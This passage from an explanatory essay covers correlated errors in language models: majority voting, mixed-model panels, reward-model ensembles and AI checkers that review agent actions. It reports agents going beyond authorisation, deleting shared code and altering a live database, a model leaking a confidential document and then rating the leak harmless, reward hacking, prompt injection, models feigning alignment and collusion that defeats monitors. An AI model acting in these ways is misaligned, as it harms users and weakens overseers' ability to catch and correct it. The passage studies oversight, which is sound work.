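Trusting a vote only when most of the samples agreed did not avoid the harm for Bahuguna's models. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples mostly disagreed. A rule that accepted the answer of eight samples if they agreed, and otherwise took all 64, saved some computing but did not improve accuracy.

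The model's confidence in each answer was no better at picking out the right one. Bahuguna compared the probability that Qwen gave to the option it chose with the probability of the next most likely option. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen option was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than the alternative. Qwen's earlier reasoning had apparently settled the answer by the time the model stated it. Higher confidence went with slightly better accuracy across different questions, but Bahuguna detected no such link among answers to the same question.

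Agreement is more informative in some other models. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that answers with the highest agreement were considerably more accurate than single samples, though still far from certain to be right. Voting helped on easy questions, but on the hardest it made no difference or made results worse.

Capable models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors can be very consistent. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. The researchers reworded each question several times without changing its meaning. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers were at least 80% consistent across the wordings, and in most of those cases every wording produced the same wrong answer. A user who saw that agreement would have had no reason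 to suspect a mistake.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives two examples of such errors. One question was about a material's behaviour over a range of conditions, including an extreme case in which electrons cannot move between sites. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the material is a superconductor, which is false in the extreme case. In three attempts at another question, the model included an extra minus sign from a published paper. The sign was correct in the paper, which calculated a related but different quantity. Both errors resemble the misconceptions that Knight and Leveson's students shared, but these came from repeated attempts by a single model.

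Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested whether voting would correct the remaining errors of reasoning models on the US law school admission test. Voting among five answers to each question had no meaningful effect. The leading models already got about 97% to 99% of questions right in a larger set of past tests, so few errors remained to correct. A much smaller model did improve when a separately trained scoring model judged the reasoning in five answers and selected among them. The scoring model had learned from official explanations of the correct answers, so it added information that the smaller model's own answers did not contain.

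*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, found that giving instances different instructions to make their errors differ did not help. Some instances were told to try small cases first, for example, and others to work backwards. More votes did not necessarily help either, because the competition limited computing time. When gpt-oss-20b went from eight attempts per problem to 32, each attempt had less time and the model's score fell from 31 to 26.

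A user can get some idea of how much voting could help before paying for many samples. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the user asks the model a set of questions with known answers, each only twice. The user can then calculate upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of voting from how often a single answer is right and how often the two answers are right or wrong together.

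These bounds can be wide. In the earlier example, a single answer is wrong 17% of the time and two answers are both wrong 7.3% of the time. A model that is always right on 60% of questions, and right about 57% of the time on the other 40%, would give nearly the same two figures. With enough votes, that model would approach 100% accuracy, while the model in the example would stay at 90%. To tell them apart, the user has to ask the same questions many more times and check whether any wrong answer keeps getting the most votes.

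## Panels of different AI models

Replacing copies of one model with models from other developers, which have different weights, makes the panel's errors less correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect on Fermi estimation, which means roughly guessing an unfamiliar quantity. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Changing the model therefore removed some of the dependence but left most of it.

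### The jury theorem and effective votes

The usual argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on questions with two possible answers, each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 68% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time in a group of nine and 97% in a group of 25. Von Neumann's voting machines relied on the same mathematics.

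To measure how far a panel falls short of independence, mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If two models have error rates a and b, their error correlation is

φ = [P(both wrong) − ab] / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

The numerator of φ, the correlation between two models' errors, is the rate at which both are wrong minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. If each model gets 32% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10%. If φ is 0.39, both are wrong on about 19%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 59% of the time.

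The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose average would be as steady as the panel's. Let v be the variance of a single vote. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n, while the average of k votes with an average correlation of φ has variance v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

| Panel size | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.56 |
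|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, much as redundancy in the beta-factor model cannot gain more than a factor of 1/β.

### Nine models with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives

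9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

No panel with that average correlation could exceed about 2.6 effective votes, whatever its size. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) later reported 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes for 32 models on three of the same collections.

Kohli also simulated nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns as the models, allowing for some items being harder than others.

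| Task | Effective votes | Best single model | Panel of nine | Nine independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better AI answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the simulation. It barely beat the best single model on the first task and lost to it on the other three. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because a user can identify the best model only by testing all of them on questions with known answers. The panel did beat its average member, which was right about 68% of the time on the first task. Giving more weight to the more reliable models closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

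All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the first task, and were right on 90.9% of these. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would have been from independent voters. The models were wrong on 29 of the pairs they agreed on, or 9.1%, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

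Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or raising the temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### Developers and accuracy

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had results for 349 models, and Stanford's HELM had results for 71. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

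This rate differs from φ, which depends on how often models are wrong on the same questions, whether or not their wrong answers match. Both matter for a vote, because the right answer may still win when two models give different wrong answers. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and good models may choose these for reasons that have little to do with shared training.

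Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after allowing for accuracy and other characteristics. Accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer on HELM, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

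A different company name does not guarantee a different model either. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Kohli likewise found that errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than between models from different developers (about 0.39). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

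Newer models also tend to err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of five much smaller models, which were right about two thirds of the time, had an average correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small one's was only 0.07, perhaps because the small models mostly fail on questions that are easy for the leading ones.

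The figure for forecasting is even higher but harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1, so two forecasters who correctly gave a coin toss a 50% chance would have identical errors. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted.

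### When every model is wrong

A large panel of models can succeed even if only one member is right, as long as the user can tell which. Its success then depends on the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the correlations between pairs of models, and therefore their average, do not determine this rate.

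Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, each with two possible answers. The table lists which models are wrong in each of two cases.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions out of four, and each pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would give the same rate for pairs (½ × ½ = ¼), so every correlation is zero and the formula gives three effective votes. But the all-wrong rate is 0 in the first case and ¼ in the second. A majority vote gets one question right in the first case and three in the second, so the effective number of votes does not determine the accuracy of a vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that this is also true of their own figures.

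The accuracy of any method that returns one of the members' answers cannot exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate, because when every member is wrong, the method has only wrong answers to choose from. This limit applies to a majority vote, a router (which sends each question to the model it expects to do best) and a cascade (which tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful). A system that writes a new answer can exceed the limit, for example by combining correct steps from several failed attempts.

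Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all wrong on the same problem. This happened on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems that every model had attempted, a rate of 0.052. Chen then fitted a standard statistical model to the overlap between pairs of models and used it to predict this rate. It predicted 0.021 with one average correlation for all pairs and 0.023 with a separate correlation for each pair. Because 17 problems is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 0.030 to 0.081, but even its lower end is above both predictions.

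A few questions that every model gets wrong would produce this gap. Suppose that all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and that each independently gets 10% of the others wrong. Two models then both fail on about 6% of questions, and ten models all fail on about 5%. This is the beta-factor model again, with the hardest questions as the shared cause. Chen's statistical model has no such group of questions, so the all-wrong rate it predicts keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows. Its predictions matched the data for pairs but became steadily less accurate for larger groups.

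How often every model is wrong also depends on the format of the questions. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, at least one model was always right. With dozens of models and four options, at least one is likely to guess correctly, but a lucky guess is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on ten questions, or 12.7%. A panel of models graded the written answers, and the all-wrong rate ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how many graders had to accept an answer.

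Even where choosing among models could improve accuracy, a user may not be able to achieve the gain. The best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, but 94.8% of the problems were solved by at least one model, so perfect selection would have gained 11 percentage points. Chen tested four routers on an easier mix of questions, where perfect selection among 15 models would have gained about four points. The most successful router captured roughly 9% of that gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another router, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the best overall model for every question.

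### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Some of the errors that models appear to share may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the models appear to fail together.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But Manrique and colleagues found that, of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed doctrine and one contained contradictory figures. The failures on these five questions are therefore weak evidence about what the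 models know.

A few mistakes in the answer key can greatly distort the measured correlation between accurate models' errors. Suppose two models independently get 5% of two-option questions wrong, and the key is wrong on another 5% chosen at random. Each model then appears to fail on 9.5% of questions, and both appear to fail on 4.75%. The measured correlation is about 0.45, although the true correlation is zero. If the two models instead independently get 35% of questions wrong, the same faulty key produces a correlation of only about 0.02.

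Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels by reversing up to 10% of their labels. The average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, but the models they used were small and wrong on more than a third of the items. Faulty labels could still explain much of the 0.56 correlation among the three leading models.

There is better evidence that bad questions only partly explain the models' shared errors. Kohli found that the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 models on several datasets, including one of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 on those statements, slightly higher than the 0.24 on the dataset with the most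 doubtful labels.

Kohli also compared the models with simulated panels of people, built by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred that people had given. These panels carried between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tasks. The draws for each item were independent, so, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, any correlation between the simulated people came from some items being harder or more ambiguous than others. That correlation was about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Uneven difficulty for people therefore accounts for less than half of the models' correlation.

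The comparison favours people, however, because the answer key was the human annotators' own majority answer. If the models consistently read "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did, that difference would count as a shared error. This may have happened, since 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine models missed were answers of "contradiction".

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

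Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share an error without knowing the right answer. They gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the claims must be false, so two models that accept both have accepted the same false claim.

Counting these contradictions gives a minimum number of shared errors. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so only someone who knows the truth can tell they are wrong. Training a model to be more consistent could therefore hide its shared errors without correcting them.

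The same experiments help to explain why choosing models from different families may achieve little. Rearranging the definition of φ gives

P(both wrong) = ab + φ√[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

The first term depends only on how accurate the models are, and it made up about half of the total. Gorbett and colleagues judged claims with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

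The researchers also trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one false and one true claim of this kind, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets and 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar ones (guessing would achieve 50%). A detector that read only the better of the two models did just as well as one that read both. A probe trained to separate true claims from false ones did better, at 90% on familiar datasets. Shared errors apparently have no special signature, and the best way to find them is to use a more accurate checker.

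### Where mixed panels help

Mixed panels work best when their members are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of varying quality. On a hard set of questions, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. But when Chen used only six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, votes from three different models beat three votes from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain varied with how Chen divided the data, but it was positive in all 60 divisions. Error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one.

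A panel can be more accurate than its individual judges even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data that used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but was more accurate than any single judge. Judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern with programs.

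Weaker models can add useful diversity, but they can also lower the accuracy of the vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% when voting without the others. On a second set of questions about the safety of AI answers, the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, and the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three-model panel.

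Li and colleagues looked for the best panels of five and seven among their 32 models. They started with the most accurate individual models and replaced one or two. In all eight cases they found a panel that was more diverse and more accurate, though accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements ranked 15th or lower for individual accuracy, while the models they replaced ranked in the top six. The strongest models' votes had overlapped. A user who searches through hundreds of panels should test the winner on new questions, since some will look good by luck.

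The user can also change how many votes a decision requires. If accepting faulty code is much worse than rejecting good code, a panel of ten reviewers might need eight approvals instead of six. The right number depends on how the reviewers' errors overlap, which may differ between faulty and good code. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to estimate this overlap and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. The resulting model predicted the loss from mistakes on items not used to build it.

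## Using copies of a model to check each other

A second instance can also act as a guard, which reads what another instance is about to do and blocks it if it looks harmful. Such checks matter most for AI agents, which run commands, send email and change files faster than people can review. The argument that a check of this kind makes an agent safe has four steps:

1. An instance rarely acts harmfully.
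2. A second instance usually notices when it does.
3. The two failures are independent.
4. Harm therefore rarely gets through.

Suppose one instance of a model acts harmfully in one task out of 1,000, and a second instance, checking the first, misses 5% of harmful actions. Multiplying these rates gives one task out of 20,000 in which a harmful action gets past the checker. If the developer measured the miss rate on one set of harmful actions and applied it to others, this calculation assumes independence, meaning that the checker does equally well whatever made the first instance act harmfully.

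How often an instance acts harmfully depends on the circumstances, so a low average rate can hide a much higher rate in rare situations. Britain's flight-planning system similarly handled 15 million plans before one stopped it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a checker for the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent may act dangerously. It may go further than the user would allow, or misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow instructions planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The model may also be misaligned, pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice at the time. Anthropic's agents had deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and had tried to alter a live database.

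The checker notices most dangerous actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside, and 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real use. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for real actions could be from about 9% to 30%. Even a 17% miss rate would make harm about six times rarer. Whether more checkers would multiply that gain depends on why the checker misses some actions.

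### Slips and dispositions

A harmful action may be a slip, caused by an unlucky random draw or a confusing document. A second copy that checks the action from its own context will probably not make the same slip. The action may instead come from a harmful disposition, a lasting tendency to act harmfully in certain situations. Training puts a disposition in the weights, so every copy has it, just as identical components share a design fault.

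A model might learn in training that skipping a safety test is acceptable when a deadline is close. One instance then skips the test, and a second instance, checking the first, reads about the same deadline and approves. The comparison with design faults is inexact, because skipping a test is a different task from judging whether another agent should skip it, and training might affect one without the other.

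To calculate what a shared disposition would do, let h be the probability of a harmful action. Let s be the share of harmful actions that come from a disposition to which the checkers are blind, and m the probability that a checker misses a slip. If k checkers miss slips independently,

P(harm gets through) = h × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ]

With h = 0.001 and m = 0.05, the number of harmful actions that get through per million tasks is:

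| Checkers | s = 0 | s = 1% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One | 50 | 60 | 145 |
| Two | 2.5 | 12 | 102 |
| Three | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

The number cannot fall below h × s, a floor like the one that the beta factor sets for pumps. When s is 10%, a test that included only slips would give a miss rate of 5%, but the real rate would be 14.5%.

There is no good estimate of s for current models. The available evidence comes from experiments in which models judge their own work or the work of similar models.

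### Models judging their own output

The simplest check is to ask a model to review what it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. They compared a model's ratings of an action shown in a user's message in a fresh conversation with its ratings of the same action made in the reply that produced it or in its next turn.

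Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. When judging repairs to real software, a model rated a working repair above a faulty one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, 92% in the turn after the repair and 89% in the same reply as the repair. Reviewing its own work in the same conversation therefore raised the share of pairs it misjudged from about one in 100 to about one in ten.

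In one test with insecure code, a model was five times more likely to approve the code when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but a 0 just after leaking the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

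Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from the shared conversation, a coupling factor that developers can remove by giving the review to a new instance. A judge with the same weights still did well in a fresh conversation, so copies can catch many of each other's errors.

Testing a reviewer on a fixed set of examples can miss this bias, so developers could overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own work. When a model rated another model's repairs, presented as its own earlier output, its score stayed at 99%. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, and many of the harmful actions came from planted instructions or staged scenarios, so the effect in long, real jobs may be larger or smaller.

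### Judges that resemble what they judge

A fresh conversation does not remove errors that come from the weights. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as

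gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

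Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers.

Part of the explanation may be that some models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a finished answer are then mostly ones the model has already failed to notice, so asking a copy to look again adds little.

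Using a different company's model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, they agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

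Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because more accurate models are also more similar to capable judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

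Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Hossain and colleagues later found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models, which is consistent with this trend. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become more likely to share models' mistakes as those mistakes become harder to find and people rely more on the checkers.

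The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and could not show that similarity causes the favourable scores. To show that, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

### Reward models with shared errors

Developers also use AI judges during training. A reward model scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad output, the trained model will produce more of it, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers can average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, hoping that the models overrate different things.

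In an early study, Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles were effective against reward hacking in experiments that used computer-generated preferences in place of human ones. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using data that people had labelled. They repeated pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, five times from different random starting points. They then trained each of the five resulting models to score outputs, five times each, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

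The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the outputs they were meant to improve. The researchers used each kind of scorer to pick the best of many candidate summaries of online posts. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original system.

| Scorer | How often the chosen summary was better |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
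| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Using models with the same pretraining removed more than half of the gain from an ensemble. Even in the more varied ensembles, the models had some errors in common. After training with one of these ensembles, an assistant gave about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the examples people had rated. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text, but when the aim was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Averaging did not help, because every model in the ensemble scored the same changes highly.

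*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for such agreement. The researchers studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored forms of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored forms of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers then trained their own pairs of models on identical data. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed at first but never closed, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models built on the same base model may therefore share a bias even if their developers use different preference data.

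Mixing base models helps only if their errors differ. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without giving it the right answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluating model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. They then averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. The reward became steadier, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the evaluators the right answer in just 1% of cases was more effective and largely prevented the collapse.

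Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces their separate errors but not the error they all share, as with repeated answers from one model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the result of training on it approaches the result of training on a reward model that has only the shared error.

Training also amplifies the shared error. In their model, ideal training multiplies the odds of an output by e^(score/λ), where λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If every reward model overrates an output by one point, its odds become about 2.7 times what they should be when λ = 1, and about 55 times when λ = 0.25. A checker that only blocks actions doesn't amplify the error in this way, but it could if a developer used its verdicts as a training signal.

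### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Many developers stack several safety techniques, an approach called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide.

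They compared seven techniques. Three adjust a model with feedback: from people, from another AI, or from a weaker supervisor (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. For each technique, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could make it fail:

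| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
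| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The paper is inconsistent about whether amplification is prone to pretence and collusion. Its summary table, which this section follows, lists amplification as prone to neither, but the discussion says it may be prone to both.

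The three feedback techniques need few resources, fit current training methods and share almost all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, even if these are less reliable by themselves. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique also fails 10% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the first has failed, both fail 8% of the time. If the second instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, both fail 3% of the time.

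Some researchers see particular promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalisation could defeat both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

Dung and Mai base their comparison on theoretical judgement and call it exploratory. Two techniques that share a failure condition may not both fail when it occurs, and the seven conditions are not equally likely. The comparison leaves out monitoring, but at least two of the conditions, collusion and tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, also apply to an AI checker.

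### Why checking may still work

One argument for using a copy of a model as a checker is that it has a different task, prompt and information from the agent it checks. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This makes it harder for planted text or a persuasive explanation to mislead both the agent and the checker. Showing the checker the withheld material made it worse at catching overeager actions.

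This reply holds only if the cause of the harmful action lies in something the checker does not share. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. That resembles the agent's mistake of going beyond what the user had authorised, so two instances with different information can still misjudge what counts as permission in the same way. Checking must also be easier than doing the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics, and less with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered.

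A harmful plan may take many actions, and detecting one of them could be enough to lead people to investigate the model and correct every copy. If a checker has an independent 83% chance of catching each action, it misses five in a row only about 0.014% of the time. But the same catch rate could mean that the checker always catches 83% of the kinds of harmful action and never catches the rest. A model disposed to one of the missed kinds could then repeat it indefinitely without raising an alarm.

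The early actions must also do little damage, and people must take the alarm seriously. Anthropic's checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 98% of the checker's alarms are false.

A third reply is that developers can measure how often harm gets past a whole system, without assuming that its parts fail independently, as testers did for the reactor protection system at Sizewell. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a measurement. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the AI checker blocked 937. Both missed 110, close to the 100 or so expected if their failures were independent. Despite this near-independence, adding the testers to the checker would have reduced the number of misses only from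 116 to 110, because the testers blocked so few commands.

Measured rates are reliable only if the tested actions resemble the ones a model would take in practice. If a harmful disposition appears only in untested situations, the tests contain no examples of it. Models that pretend to be aligned would be especially hard to test this way.

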